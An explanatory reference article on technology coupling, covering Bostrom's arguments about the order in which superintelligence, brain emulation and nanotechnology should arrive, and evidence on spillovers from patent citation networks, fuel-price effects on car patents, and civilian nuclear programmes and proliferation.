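# Technology coupling and the limits of choosing which transformative technology arrives first

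## What technology coupling is and which orders of arrival people have wanted

Technology coupling is the tendency for the development of one technology to bring about or speed up another, so that their arrival dates move together. The idea comes from writing on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Several writers in that field have argued that the world would be safer if certain powerful technologies arrived in a particular order. Coupling is a problem for any plan based on this argument, because money spent to speed up the wanted technology may also speed up the unwanted one.

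Suppose a foundation doubts that anyone could control artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all cognitive work. Its staff think a computer copy of a human brain would be easier to live with, since it would think and want roughly as a person does, so they try to help the copy arrive first. They fund faster microscopes, software that traces neurons through images of brain tissue, and mathematical models of how small circuits of neurons learn. Ten years later, nobody has copied a brain, because the job needs far more scanning than the grants could buy. But the circuit models have been published, and an engineer at an AI company finds in them a learning method that her own systems lack. She uses it to finish an AGI some years before the company would otherwise have managed it.

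The foundation is invented, but the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes the same problem in general terms in *Superintelligence* (2014). Someone might rank brain emulation best, AI designed from scratch second, and brain-inspired AI worst. If work on emulation tends to produce brain-inspired AI first, that person would do better to push for AI designed from scratch than for emulation.

### The technologies in question

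A whole brain emulation is a computer program that reproduces a particular brain's workings closely enough to behave as that brain would. In *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, Sandberg (2014) divides the work into automatically scanning a brain, decoding its circuitry, and running a simulation of it on a computer with a virtual or physical body. He considered the project far beyond the capabilities of the time. In an article for The Conversation, Bostrom describes how it might be done. Technicians would freeze a brain or turn it to a glassy solid, cut it into thin slices and feed the slices through an array of microscopes. Image-recognition software would then work out from the images which neurons connect to which.

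The resulting map is called a connectome, and connectomics is the science of making such maps. To turn a connectome into something that can run, somebody still has to add a model of how each type of neuron responds to its inputs. Bostrom thinks all this would take very sophisticated equipment but no deep theoretical discovery, since the builders have to copy the parts but need not understand how they produce thought. Much of the work will be only partial brain emulation, which includes models of a single brain region or mechanism and methods for making such models.

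Brain-inspired AI is built on principles learned from the brain but does not copy any individual brain. Bostrom calls it neuromorphic AI, a name easily confused with neuromorphic chips, which are a kind of hardware. Eth (2017) compares the safety of different routes to AGI and places brain-inspired AI between whole brain emulation and what he calls de novo AGI, which engineers would build from the ground up. The line between brain-inspired AI and emulation is blurry. In an endnote to *Superintelligence*, Bostrom suggests drawing it by whether the system reproduces the values, or the full range of mental tendencies, of a particular person or of a generic human being. He chose this criterion because it would plausibly affect how hard the system is to control.

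The remaining technologies deal with matter and living things. Protein design means finding a chain of amino acids that will fold into a chosen shape and do a chosen job, such as binding to a virus. Molecular nanotechnology is the proposed ability to build objects to atomic precision. Its central device would be an assembler, a machine that could make a wide range of structures given a design, feedstock chemicals and energy. Bostrom's main fear about it in *Existential Risks* (2002) was that self-replicating robots the size of bacteria could feed on organic matter and destroy the biosphere. He thought such a robot would be considerably easier to develop than an effective defence against it, so he expected a period of vulnerability before the defence was ready.

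### Differential technology development

Most discussion of preferred orders draws on a policy idea from the same 2002 paper. Bostrom called it differential technological development (now usually differential technology development) and defined it as "trying to retard the implementation of dangerous technologies and accelerate implementation of beneficial technologies". The aim is for protection to come first, and he gave special weight to technologies that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In biotechnology, he wanted to promote vaccines, antiviral drugs, sensors and diagnostics, and to delay biological weapons for as long as possible. He considered an advance that helps attack and defence equally to be neutral for security, except when made by countries that "we identify as responsible".

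He concentrated on speed and sequence because he thought bans would be broken. He argued that if a feasible technology has large commercial potential, it is probably impossible to prevent its development in a world of many independent powers and limited surveillance, at least where the work needs no rare materials or large factories. An imperfectly enforced ban may be enough for some technologies, such as chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, because a little cheating does only a little harm. But a single violation of a ban on robots that replicate themselves in the wild could end humanity.

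In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom developed the premise into what he calls the technological completion conjecture. It holds that as long as scientific and technological effort does not effectively cease, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. He compares these capabilities to a large box and research to sand poured into it. Where the sand is poured determines where it piles up, but the box eventually fills if the pouring continues.

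Scientists who oppose a funding cut often argue from something like this conjecture that steering is futile, because somebody else will do the work anyway. Bostrom points out that they almost never make the same objection to a funding increase, though it should apply equally. He also thinks the inference fails. The effort might cease, for example because of a catastrophe. Even if every capability does arrive, it still matters when it arrives, who develops it and in what circumstances.

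Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, finds the 2002 passage too dismissive of bans. He compares a ban to the lock on a front door, which won't stop a determined burglar but is still worth having. He cites nuclear power, where public opposition seems to have stopped or long delayed certain kinds of reactor technology by making them too expensive to pursue, without any direct prohibition. On this view, a technology's commercial potential depends partly on public sentiment. He also points to the Dutch firm ASML, which has a near-monopoly on the most advanced machines for printing computer chips, and doubts that rivals could match it in less than a decade.

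For judging a preferred order, these two positions are closer than they look. Someone who wants one technology to come before another needs only to delay the second until the first arrives, not to stop it for good. Nielsen's examples are all of delay, and Bostrom never denied that delay is possible. His premise does rule out the easy answer, in which the dangerous technology never comes.

Nielsen objects that people disagree about which technologies are protective. Many analysts of the American missile shield programme in the 1980s feared that a shield, though it looks purely defensive, would make the country behind it more willing to strike first. Brain-computer interfaces might help people keep up with machines, or might give companies and governments a way to dominate individuals. He reports that well-informed people think the answers in such cases are obvious but give opposite ones. A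 preferred order therefore depends on a contestable judgement about what is safe, even before coupling is considered.

### Coupling and its four kinds

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom calls two technologies coupled when their timing is predictably related, so that developing one has "a robust tendency to lead to the development of the other". The other technology may be a necessary precursor or an "obvious and irresistible application or subsequent step". The term comes from Carl Shulman, another writer on existential risk. Bostrom says that anyone applying differential technology development has to take coupling into account.

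He therefore warns that speeding up a wanted technology is no use if the only way to get it is to develop an extremely undesirable precursor, or if getting it would immediately produce an extremely undesirable successor. Brain emulation could have both problems. The work might produce brain-inspired AI on the way, and a successful emulation would still be followed by a transition to a more powerful kind of AI.

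Words such as "robust" and "irresistible" make this definition demanding, and Bostrom himself says that the degree of coupling between emulation and brain-inspired AI is debatable. It is more useful for a funder to treat coupling as a matter of degree. A grant programme that brings the wanted technology forward by four years and the unwanted one by one year may well be worthwhile. If both come forward by four years, the gap between them stays the same. In the extreme case, Bostrom imagines a "universal accelerator" that speeds up everything, so that events unfold just as before, only faster.

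His own further examples also go beyond precursors and successors. He expects a push toward emulation to boost neuroscience in general, and with it lie detection, techniques for manipulating minds, and various medical advances. Lie detection and emulation draw on the same findings, though neither is needed to build the other. He adds that the size of the boost would depend on where the money came from, and that there might be no net gain for neuroscience if the funds for emulation came entirely out of ordinary neuroscience.

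It helps, then, to have a finer sorting. The one below is this reference's own, and not Bostrom's.

- **Precursor.** Developers cannot reach one technology without first developing the other. Example: nobody can emulate a whole brain without first being able to model small parts of one.
- **By-product.** Research aimed at one technology yields findings or components that somebody can use for another. Example: a circuit model made for an emulation project shows an AI engineer a better learning method.
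- **Shared input.** Two technologies both depend on some third thing, so that more or cheaper supply of it speeds both. Example: faster computers help people who simulate brains and people who train AI.
- **Tool.** One technology, once it works, speeds research on another. Example: an AI system that designs proteins shortens the work of a biotechnology laboratory.

This list has no separate entry for Bostrom's dangerous successor because such a successor can arise in more than one way. The wanted technology is a precursor if the successor would be impossible without it, and a tool if it only speeds up research on the successor.

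These kinds of coupling affect the order of arrival differently. If X is a true precursor of Y, X comes first, and no amount of funding will reverse that. If the coupling is through by-products of research, the unwanted technology may come first, come later or gain nothing, depending on which findings the research yields and whether anybody uses them. Cheaper shared inputs speed up both technologies, but seldom by the same amount, since one may be held up by something else. If one technology is a tool for developing the other, it has most of its effect after it arrives, so the second technology can follow much sooner than its past progress would suggest.

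Two technologies can be linked in several of these ways at once, and the links can run in opposite directions. Bostrom expected molecular nanotechnology to make brain emulation much easier, which makes nanotechnology a tool for emulation. He also expected superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms people at practically everything, to be a tool for nanotechnology, making progress in it much faster.

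### The orders people have preferred

The best-known preferred order puts superintelligence before molecular nanotechnology and advanced biotechnology. The main reason, according to *Superintelligence*, is that a superintelligence that turned out well could reduce the existential risks of nanotechnology, while nanotechnology would do little about the risks of superintelligence. If superintelligence comes first, humanity faces only the risks of superintelligence. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity has to survive its risks and then face those of superintelligence as well.

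Suppose the arrival of nanotechnology carries a chance *p*₁ of catastrophe and the arrival of superintelligence a chance *p*₂. A catastrophe of this sort can happen only once, so the total risk with nanotechnology first is *p*₁ + (1 − *p*₁)*p*₂. With superintelligence first, the total is just *p*₂, on the generous assumption that a well-behaved superintelligence removes the risk from nanotechnology entirely. With illustrative values of 10% for *p*₁ and 20% for *p*₂, the totals are 28% and 20%. Superintelligence first gives the lower total however large *p*₂ is, which is why Bostrom can say that there might be a case for hastening superintelligence even if it is the riskiest technology of all.

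The weakest part of this case is that the sum uses the same *p*₂ for both orders. If nanotechnology comes first because superintelligence comes later, researchers have longer to work out how to control superintelligence. If the extra time halves *p*₂ to 10%, the total risk with nanotechnology first is 19%, slightly below the 20% for an early superintelligence. Bostrom accepts the general point and gives several reasons to expect the risk of superintelligence to fall over decades.

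He also describes an argument for the opposite order. Nanotechnology or synthetic biology might be the easier challenge, and facing it first could force countries to build better institutions and cooperate more closely before they have to deal with superintelligence. He leaves that argument open and says it needs assessing case by case.

Opinion about which technologies should arrive first has shifted since 2002, when Bostrom listed superintelligence among those especially worth promoting. Nielsen suspects that few people in 2024 would count work on superintelligence as differential technology development. He wonders whether the change reflects what people happened to be worrying about in each period, nanotechnology then and AI now. He also objects to one step in the original reasoning, because superintelligence would make the nanotechnology problem worse if it helped attackers more than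 defenders. Even so, he now thinks it at least plausible that protective uses of superintelligence will be essential.

The other order people have often discussed is whether brain emulation should come before other kinds of AI. Katja Grace's reading-group summary of Bostrom's chapter, *Superintelligence 27* (2015), lists the claimed benefits of having emulation first: people understand human minds better than they would understand an alien design, an emulation might inherit human values, and the change from human to machine intelligence might be slower, which would leave more time to correct mistakes. The main reason for wanting emulation later, or not at all, is that other kinds of AI would still follow it, so the world would go through two dangerous transitions. Bostrom writes out the formula given above for this pair. He thinks emulation probably lowers the risk of the first transition,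 but its effect on the total risk is unclear.

Bostrom proposes a third order, which gets less attention. In The Conversation, he says that perhaps the most attractive path is to improve human thinking first, through genetic engineering and better institutions, and only then build superintelligence. He says the two are coupled, because smarter people would make faster progress in computer science and machines would overtake them sooner. This coupling would bring superintelligence forward without threatening the order. Bostrom still favours this path because he would rather have more competent people in charge of the transition, even if it comes somewhat earlier.

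All of these are preferences about the order in which technologies arrive, and they are easy to confuse with a preference for speed. Some people do want speed regardless of order, because people alive now will die of ordinary causes while they wait for technologies that might save them. But a person who backs early superintelligence only as protection against nanotechnology gains nothing from faster progress that leaves the order unchanged. An endnote in *Superintelligence* says that developing superintelligence earlier prevents the other dangers only if doing so moves it ahead of them.

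The preferences can also conflict. In 2002 Bostrom noted an exception to his case for superintelligence before nanotechnology. If it is important that superintelligence come through brain emulation, nanotechnology might have to come first, as a tool for making emulations. A funder who holds both preferences may have to give one up.

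## How to test whether one technology pulls another forward

A funder needs to estimate how much sooner an unwanted technology would arrive because of a push for another one, and to give reasons that another person could check. A plausible story about how one technology helps the other is not enough, because people can invent such a story for almost any pair. Answering four questions in order provides most of what the estimate requires.

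1. What would the two technologies share?
2. Who would carry it from one to the other, and why?
3. Would the second technology have had it anyway?
4. How many years would it save?

The shared component is usually knowledge, a tool, data, trained people, money or demand. A narrowly defined component is easier to test. "Neuroscience" is too broad, but we can check whether an engineer can use a particular model of how a circuit of neurons learns. Two projects can use the same knowledge or data at once, but not the same people or money. Hiring a researcher to scan brains takes her away from other work, so a push on one technology may slow the other until she changes jobs and takes her skills with her. Demand is the easiest component to overlook. Drivers who want to spend less on fuel may buy an electric car or a more efficient petrol car, so a rise in that demand can help both technologies.

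A component of one technology makes no difference to another until somebody applies it there. That person has to know about the component, understand it, be free to use it and expect to gain from it. In the invented case of the foundation that funded brain emulation, all four conditions held, because the grant-holders published their circuit models and the engineer's own systems lacked a learning method. If the foundation had kept the models confidential, or her systems had already learned well, the coupling would have been much weaker. An analyst who cannot name anyone likely to apply the component should lower the estimate of the coupling, but not to zero, since someone the analyst hasn't thought of may still apply it.

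Sometimes the carrier is obvious and the third question is the hard one. Nielsen and many others have argued that some work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, has plausibly sped up progress toward superintelligence. Alignment researchers often have the same employer as people who build more capable systems, so it is easy to see how a technique would pass from one group to the other. It is much harder to tell whether someone would soon have found the same technique for commercial reasons. To judge that, an analyst would want to know how many other groups were working on the problem and whether they were already close.

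The last question requires two dates for AGI's arrival, one with the push and one without it. Suppose the AI company needs a better learning method and enough computing power to run it. Without the foundation's grants, it would find the method in year 12. With them, it finds the method in year 6, but powerful enough computers do not appear until year 9. The grants therefore bring AGI forward by three years, from year 12 to year 9. Suppose there is also an even chance that an unconnected university group would have published an equivalent method by year 9. If it would have, the grants save no time, so the expected saving is a year and a half. The pull fraction is this expected saving divided by the number of years the same grants bring emulation forward, and it largely determines whether a push can change which technology arrives first.

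Nobody can observe when a technology would have arrived if another had not pulled it forward, so that date has to be estimated. The best available check on such estimates is the record of older technologies.

### Patent networks

Each patent cites earlier patents that the invention builds on, so citations show roughly which fields draw on which. In *Innovation Network*, Acemoglu, Akcigit and Kerr (2016) used these citations to test whether progress in one field predicts later progress in the fields that draw on it. They studied 1.8 million US patents applied for between 1975 and 2004, each with at least one inventor living in an American metropolitan area. The patent office's scheme sorts these patents into 36 subcategories and, more finely, 484 classes.

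They call a field upstream of another if the other cites it. From citations before 1995, they measured how often patents in each field cited patents in every other field one year after the earlier patent, two years after, and so on up to ten. They then predicted patenting after 1994:

expected patents in field *j* in year *t* = Σₖ Σₐ (rate at which *j* cites *k* after *a* years) × (patents in *k* in year *t* − *a*)

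The sum runs over every other field *k* and over lags *a* from one to ten years. The main test excludes a field's citations to itself, even though they are the majority of all citations, because a field's past and future can move together for many reasons unrelated to one invention helping another, such as steadily rising government funding.

The patent subcategories "Nuclear & X-rays" and "Chemicals: Coating" illustrate the idea. They produced patents at similar rates in 1975–1984. The nuclear field took about a quarter of its outside input from electrical measuring and testing, while coating took a similar share from miscellaneous chemicals. Over the next ten years, electrical measuring grew substantially less than miscellaneous chemicals. In the decade after 1995, coating grew twice as much as the nuclear field.

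Across the 36 subcategories, 10% more expected patenting was associated with about 8% more actual patenting, and the prediction accounted for 55% of the variation in patenting levels. Much of that 55% is because big fields stay big. When Acemoglu and colleagues removed each field's long-run size and the fluctuations common to all fields, the prediction accounted for 14% of the remaining variation. The estimated effect hardly changed for the subcategories (8.5% more actual patenting for every 10% more expected), but it fell to 3–4% for the finer classes.

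They also ran the calculation backwards, using growth in the fields that cite a given field instead of growth in the fields it cites. If a general boom in one area of technology, or demand from users further downstream, had produced the result, the reversed calculation should have predicted about as well. Instead, growth in the upstream fields accounted for most of the predictive power. Only about the ten most important upstream fields made a clear difference to a given field, so anyone testing a coupling has a short list of candidates to check. One weakness is that the results depend on keeping at least some computer and communications fields in the data.

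Pichler, Lafond and Farmer (2020), in *Technological interdependencies predict innovation dynamics*, tried to predict growth rates in patenting, which are harder to predict than patenting levels because they change more abruptly. They used 9.83 million US patents granted from 1836 to 2017 and more than 91 million citations among some 650 fields. Fields that cited fast-growing fields tended to grow fast themselves. This link was far stronger than in 1,000 artificial networks they made by reassigning the citations at random, and it has tended to strengthen over time.

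Their model gives each field a long-run growth rate of

*g*ᵢ = *αλ*ᵢ + *β* Σⱼ *W*ᵢⱼ *g*ⱼ

Here *λ*ᵢ is the growth of research effort in field *i*, *α* is how strongly that effort affects new knowledge, and *W*ᵢⱼ is the share of field *i*'s citations that go to field *j*. *β* measures how much existing knowledge, from any field, matters to new work. In this equation, extra effort in one field also speeds up the fields that draw on it. Consider two fields that draw equally on each other, with *α* and *β* both at 0.5, and research effort growing at 2% a year in one and 5% in the other. Doubling the 2% to 4% raises that field's long-run growth from 2.75% to 4.25%. The other field, which gets no extra effort, rises from 4.25% to 4.75%, a third of the first field's gain. Pichler and colleagues chose these values for clarity. When they fitted the model to real patents, *β* was between 0.85 and 0.94,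 which implies stronger spillovers.

They then fitted the model to data up to 2002, used it to predict each year from 2003 to 2017, and compared it with a standard method that extrapolates each field from its own past. The model's average error was 28 percentage points smaller when they gave it the neighbouring fields' actual later growth, and about 20 points smaller when they gave it only what anyone could have known in 2002. Funders never know later growth in advance, and without that information the model's results were less consistent. It did better than the standard method in 63% of fields but significantly worse in 18%.

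Neither study establishes that work in one field caused progress in another. Growing sales of mobile phones could raise patenting in batteries, screens and radio at the same time, and patents in those fields might well cite one another. This problem is greater for Pichler and colleagues, who correlate growth in neighbouring fields over the same years. Acemoglu and colleagues use only earlier upstream patents and run the reversed test, but they too leave the causal effect of patenting for further research. *A new mapping of technological interdependence* (2023) adds that patent laws and examination procedures influence citations, and instead measures the links between fields from the text of 6.5 million patent abstracts.

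Citations also do not answer the third question, because an inventor who cites a patent might have managed without it or found a substitute a month later. Both teams study established fields, whereas brain emulation and AGI would be large leaps. Pichler and colleagues point out that keeping their list of fields fixed ignores the emergence of breakthrough technologies, and Acemoglu and colleagues wonder whether large leaps follow the same pattern as ordinary invention. Patent networks therefore give good grounds for expecting some pull between neighbouring technologies and help identify its likeliest sources, but they cannot show how many years one technology would bring another forward.

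### Steering carmakers with fuel prices

One way to test for cause is to find an outside factor that favoured one technology over another and see how inventors responded. *Carbon taxes, path dependency and directed technical change* (Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, 2016) does this with fuel prices and cars. It counts patents across 80 countries, classing those for electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles as clean and those for internal combustion engines as dirty. Hémous, a co-author, explains the design in a 2024 lecture, *Green Innovation and Climate Policies*.

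Fuel prices move with many other things that affect inventors, so the researchers calculated a separate fuel price for each firm. A country's fuel taxes affect a carmaker that sells mostly there more than a rival that sells mostly elsewhere. They weighted prices in 25 countries by each firm's likely market share in each country, which they inferred from where the firm had patented before the study period, 1978 to 2005. They compared these prices with the firm's patents two years later, allowing for lasting differences between firms and for changes that affected all firms in a given year.

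Firms that faced higher fuel prices produced more clean patents and fewer dirty ones. Hémous reports that the effect differed among the dirty patents. For those that did nothing for fuel efficiency, the elasticity was about −0.8, so a 10% higher fuel price went with roughly 8% fewer patents. For "grey" patents, which make combustion engines more efficient, the estimate was positive but below 0.3 and not statistically distinguishable from zero. Expensive fuel thus did not clearly discourage efficiency improvements to the old technology, as one would expect if the component it shares with the clean technology is demand for saving fuel.

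The study also found path dependence, meaning that past inventions shape the direction of later ones. Firms with a history of clean patents tended to produce more clean patents, and the same was true of dirty patents. Firms also tended to produce more of the type of patent that was common where their inventors worked.

An economic model that Hémous built with Acemoglu, Aghion and Bursztyn suggests how strong this effect can be. Companies do research where they expect the most profit, and a more advanced technology usually has the larger market. If researchers are equally productive in both fields, then in a simple case of the model

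(profit from clean research) ÷ (profit from dirty research) = (1 + *q*) × (*A*c ÷ *A*d)

where *A*c and *A*d are how advanced the clean and dirty technologies are and *q* is the rate of subsidy for clean research. If the dirty technology is twice as advanced, clean research earns half as much, and it takes a 100% subsidy to make the two equal. At four times as advanced, it takes 300%. The simple case assumes a particular degree of competition between the two technologies. If customers switch between them more readily, the required subsidy rises faster as the gap widens.

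Hémous draws two lessons that also apply to choosing which technology arrives first. Waiting makes it more expensive to push the lagging technology ahead, because the leading one keeps improving. But the push can be temporary, because companies choose the clean technology without a subsidy once it has overtaken the dirty one. An intermediate technology can disrupt this shift. In a later model fitted to American electricity, Hémous and colleagues found that cheap shale gas, which pollutes less than coal, drew research away from renewable sources and back towards fossil fuels.

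All this is fairly strong evidence that deliberate policy can change the direction of invention. But fuel prices affect every customer of an industry for years, and few funders of brain research have nearly that much influence. Clean and dirty cars also compete for the same buyers, so promoting one takes business from the other. Emulation and brain-inspired AI do not compete in that way, and a discovery made for the first may help the second.

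### Civilian nuclear power and the bomb

Nuclear energy and nuclear weapons share components more clearly than most pairs of technologies. Power reactors produce plutonium as a by-product. A country that enriches uranium for reactor fuel can use the same kind of plant to enrich it further for weapons, and the physicists and engineers it trains could work on either. Political scientists have nevertheless reached opposite conclusions about whether civilian nuclear programmes spread nuclear weapons.

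*Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann, 2009) covers more than 2,000 agreements, signed between 1950 and 2000, in which one country promised another nuclear technology, materials or know-how for peaceful use. Countries that received such help were more likely to start weapons programmes and more likely to succeed, especially if they also faced a security threat. The paper supports these statistics with short case studies of India and Pakistan. Even training scientists or supplying a small research reactor, which suppliers often regard as harmless, raised the risk. For example, according to a guest post for the Council on Foreign Relations, Iran secretly practised extracting plutonium between 1988 and 1992 from fuel pellets it had irradiated in its research reactor in Tehran.

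Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, looked instead at whether countries with a power reactor were more likely to begin pursuing nuclear weapons the following year, using data on each country for each year from 1954 to 2000. He used the one-year delay to reduce the risk of counting cases in which the weapons programme had led to the reactor. Countries with a working power reactor started weapons programmes at a rate of 0.17% a year, compared with 0.25% for countries without one. When he also counted reactors under construction, countries with reactors had the higher rate, at 0.51% compared with 0.20%.

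These percentages rest on very few events. Multiplying them by the number of entries gives one start against fourteen in the first comparison, and four against eleven in the second. Miller acknowledges that having so few events limits what statistics can detect. He also fitted nine models, most of which controlled for wealth and industry or for political circumstances such as rivalries and alliances. Energy programmes were associated with a lower chance of pursuing weapons in seven of the models, but the effect was not statistically distinguishable from zero in any of the nine. In the model that most supported the usual worry, which controlled for wealth and industry, an energy programme raised the odds of starting to pursue weapons by 40%. Having a basic industrial capacity multiplied the odds by about seven.

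Among countries that pursued nuclear weapons from 1954 onwards, four of nine with a nuclear energy programme succeeded, compared with three of eight without one. Even this small difference depends on how North Korea is classified. If it is counted as having had an energy programme, the success rates become 50% and 28.5%. That would seem to support the usual worry that energy programmes help countries acquire weapons, but other researchers' lists of weapons programmes do not show the same pattern.

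Miller argues that reactors make a bomb politically harder, even if they make it technically easier, largely because governments foresaw the danger. A country with an energy programme buys openly from foreign firms, usually accepts inspections, and needs fuel that suppliers can cut off. Declassified American intelligence assessments were underestimates 14.8% of the time when the country had a power reactor built or under way, and 51.5% of the time when it had none. In any given year, countries pursuing weapons were more than three times as likely to face American sanctions if they had an energy programme.

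Sweden shows how the restraint can work. It set up its nuclear energy programme in the late 1940s partly to prepare for a weapons programme. But its reactors used heavy water from the United States, and using them for weapons would have broken the spirit of the supply agreement. Switching to a cheaper reactor design meant buying enriched fuel from the Americans too, and accepting inspections. This dependence was a significant reason Sweden gave up the bomb, though not the only one.

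The two researchers disagree partly because they measured different things. Fuhrmann counted agreements, many of which covered research or training. More than twenty countries in his data signed agreements on nuclear power but never began to build a power reactor, and Miller counts them as having no energy programme. Miller left out research reactors on purpose because he thinks a test of whether nuclear know-how in general leads to weapons would be nearly circular, since building a bomb requires such know-how.

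In separate work, Fuhrmann found that suppliers give civilian nuclear aid to strengthen their allies, to court the enemies of their enemies, and, if the supplier is a democracy, to support other democracies. A country that attracts aid because it has a powerful enemy may want the bomb for the same reason, so the threat, rather than the aid, could explain some of the link between aid and weapons. Miller's comparison has a similar problem, because countries that can afford power reactors differ from those that cannot in ways his models may only partly capture.

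Both findings could be right. Training and research equipment give a country useful knowledge and attract relatively little attention, whereas a full power programme provides more knowledge and materials but also exposes the country to inspectors and suppliers. The second question in assessing a new coupling therefore has to cover the people who would try to stop a transfer as well as those who would make it. The comparison is limited because after 1945 everybody knew the bomb worked, and the issue was who would get it next. A race to build something for the first time may offer fewer chances to watch and intervene.

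### Commercial potential as a public choice

Besides inspecting Sweden's reactors, American officials kept the price of enriched uranium low in those years so that other countries would choose the kind of reactor less suited to making weapons. Swedish planners then found that this kind made better financial sense, in part because of the American pricing policy.

This supports Nielsen's case for imperfect bans, which rests on commercial potential being "far from intrinsic to the technology". Nielsen argues that public opposition took away the commercial potential of the reactors in his example. This answers the objection that the reactors lacked large commercial potential and so leave Bostrom's premise intact. If governments and voters can remove a technology's commercial potential, a claim that it is too profitable to stop is partly a prediction about what they will choose.

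He also says such choices are most needed when a technology's risks to the customer are not obvious and immediate, because markets make technology safer when they are. The de Havilland Comet, the first commercial jet airliner, crashed three times in its first year and never recovered commercially, and rival manufacturers quickly learned to build safer aircraft. Refrigerator makers switched from ammonia to CFCs for similar reasons. But CFCs damaged the ozone layer, which harmed everyone rather than particular customers, and it took an international agreement in 1987 to start phasing them out. Most dangers raised in arguments about which technology should come first are also spread across everyone, so market pressure alone is unlikely to hold back the unwanted technology.

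The evidence on fuel prices suggests that such policies can change the direction of innovation but fall well short of a ban. A 10% price rise that cuts one class of patents by 8% still leaves the other 92%. That reduction may be enough for someone who only needs a delay.

Restrictions also affect the test's result, because whether the second technology would have had the component anyway depends on how many others are free to develop it. Suppose governments forbid companies to work on new learning methods for AI. Fewer people would then find such a method independently, so one published by a brain emulation project would bring AGI forward by more than it would without the ban. A funder who supports both the restriction and the emulation project should check the project's publications more carefully once the restriction is in force.

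### Common errors

The easiest mistake is to treat a similarity between two technologies as evidence that one pulls the other forward. In 1946 the Acheson-Lilienthal report, an American study of how to control atomic energy internationally, concluded that weapons and peaceful uses required the same industry and technology. In 1983 the CIA found no identifiable weapons programme in Iraq, and judged that a bomb by the 1990s would depend critically on a foreign supplier providing a large reactor, preferably a power reactor. Iraq instead obtained uranium enrichment technology, largely unnoticed, and Miller thinks it was probably only a few years from a rudimentary weapon when the aftermath of the 1990–91 Gulf War ended the programme. Power reactors and weapons were similar, but that similarity led analysts to watch reactors rather than enrichment.

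Iraq's route is also relevant to cases where the help would have come from another source anyway. Miller cites work by Scott Kemp showing that a country with fairly modest skills could build its own gas centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, without a reactor and with little chance of discovery. For such a country, plutonium from a power reactor contributes only the time it saves compared with centrifuges. Comparing it with having no route to a bomb would greatly overstate the reactor's contribution. Similarly, a brain model that solves a problem AI engineers were about to solve another way contributes only the time it saves them.

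The pull can also run in the opposite direction. Of the seventeen countries that pursued nuclear weapons between 1954 and 2009, ten had a nuclear energy programme at some point during the attempt. This overlap is weaker evidence that energy programmes lead to weapons than it looks, because the energy programme came first in only five of the ten, and only Argentina had a power reactor running before its weapons programme began. In France, South Africa, South Korea, Taiwan and North Korea, construction of power reactors started after the weapons programme did. When someone wants one technology to arrive before another, the test should examine whether progress on the other speeds up the preferred one. If AI companies are about to produce software that traces neurons far better than today's, a foundation that funds its own version will bring brain emulation forward very little.

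## From brain emulation research to brain-inspired AI

Bostrom worried that work on brain emulation might produce brain-inspired AI before it produced an emulation. Critics of emulation research have since developed that worry into a four-step argument. An emulation needs both a scan of a brain and the rules by which its neurons compute and change. Researchers will learn those rules piecemeal. Some pieces will be enough to improve an AI system long before researchers have all the pieces they need to reproduce a person. Other people have the money and the motive to use each piece as it appears.

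If all four steps hold, a foundation that funds brain emulation research is quite likely to get brain-inspired AI instead. The first two steps are fairly well supported. The last two are harder to judge because AI has so far taken little from neuroscience.

### What an emulation needs besides a scan

djbinder (2026), in *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a memo on the discussion forum LessWrong, divides the work of emulation into scanning and functionalization. Scanning finds the state of one particular brain, including the strength of its synapses, the junctions between neurons. Functionalization means learning the rules by which neurons respond to their inputs and change over time. The roundworm *C. elegans* shows how far a wiring map alone can take people. It has only about 300 neurons, and biologists have had the complete map for nearly forty years, but nobody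 has faithfully emulated the animal. The most advanced simulation of it can reproduce basic movements but cannot learn.

Slower neural processes are harder to functionalize. Physiologists understand fairly well how a neuron responds to a signal within milliseconds. They know less about how synapses strengthen or weaken over minutes and hours, and even less about how neurons grow and prune connections over days and weeks. A model that includes only the fast processes is like an AI system whose training has stopped. It might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it could not form new memories.

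The slow changes are hard to study because microscopes that can show individual synapses need dead, specially prepared tissue, so they capture only a single moment. Researchers can measure neurons repeatedly in a dish, but those neurons may not behave as they would in a brain. The most direct approach, according to djbinder, would be to grow neurons of a known type, stimulate them, and destroy them at set times to see how their molecules have changed. A million such measurements might cost $100 million, and a hundred million might cost $5–10 billion. Nobody knows how many measurements would be needed, since nobody has tried to learn the full rules for even one type of neuron.

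Small errors in these rules could matter a lot. Antidepressants alter how people process emotion, lack of sleep disrupts memory, and a difference of one amino acid in a single enzyme measurably affects how people think. djbinder expects an emulation with slightly wrong rules to have a recognisable but altered personality, like the original person after long use of a drug.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom assumed that builders could copy a brain's parts without understanding how they produce thought. The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours similarly expects, in *Whole brain emulation*, that if people build emulations by scanning brains and simulating them accurately, those two steps will be the limiting factors. In that case most of the by-products would be microscopes and image-processing software, which would be little help to an AI engineer trying to work out how to build a mind. 80,000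 Hours still lists the use of emulation technology in less safe types of AI as a reason against the research.

If djbinder is right that the rules of change are the critical uncertainty, a serious emulation project will have to spend much of its effort finding out how brains learn. An AI company would pay a good deal for the same knowledge. Some people go further and think that nobody will emulate a brain without first understanding it well enough to write an AGI that works in a similar way. In that case, brain-inspired AI could follow as soon as researchers had the understanding they needed for emulation. The coupling is stronger the more emulation depends on understanding the brain.

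### Why useful pieces would come before a whole person

Even an accurate long-term model of one neuron counts as a partial brain emulation, though it cannot think or speak. Critics worry about any partial emulation that captures some of what makes human brains so capable.

Research could conceivably yield no such pieces. A team might spend 95% of its time building a scanner, collect no data until it worked, and then get everything at once. Critics think this very unlikely, because the features of a brain differ so much in how hard they are to observe and model. Some animals have far smaller brains than others. Some regions lie deep in the tissue, and some types of cell are rare. Electrical signals last milliseconds, while changes in gene activity take hours. Every instrument also involves trade-offs among qualities such as coverage, sharpness, speed and cost.

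Progress in brain mapping fits this description. According to Google Research's *A connectomics milestone*, the largest brain map by number of neurons covers a male fruit fly, with more than 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. A human brain has 86 billion neurons, about half a million times as many. Many partial results are possible between the two.

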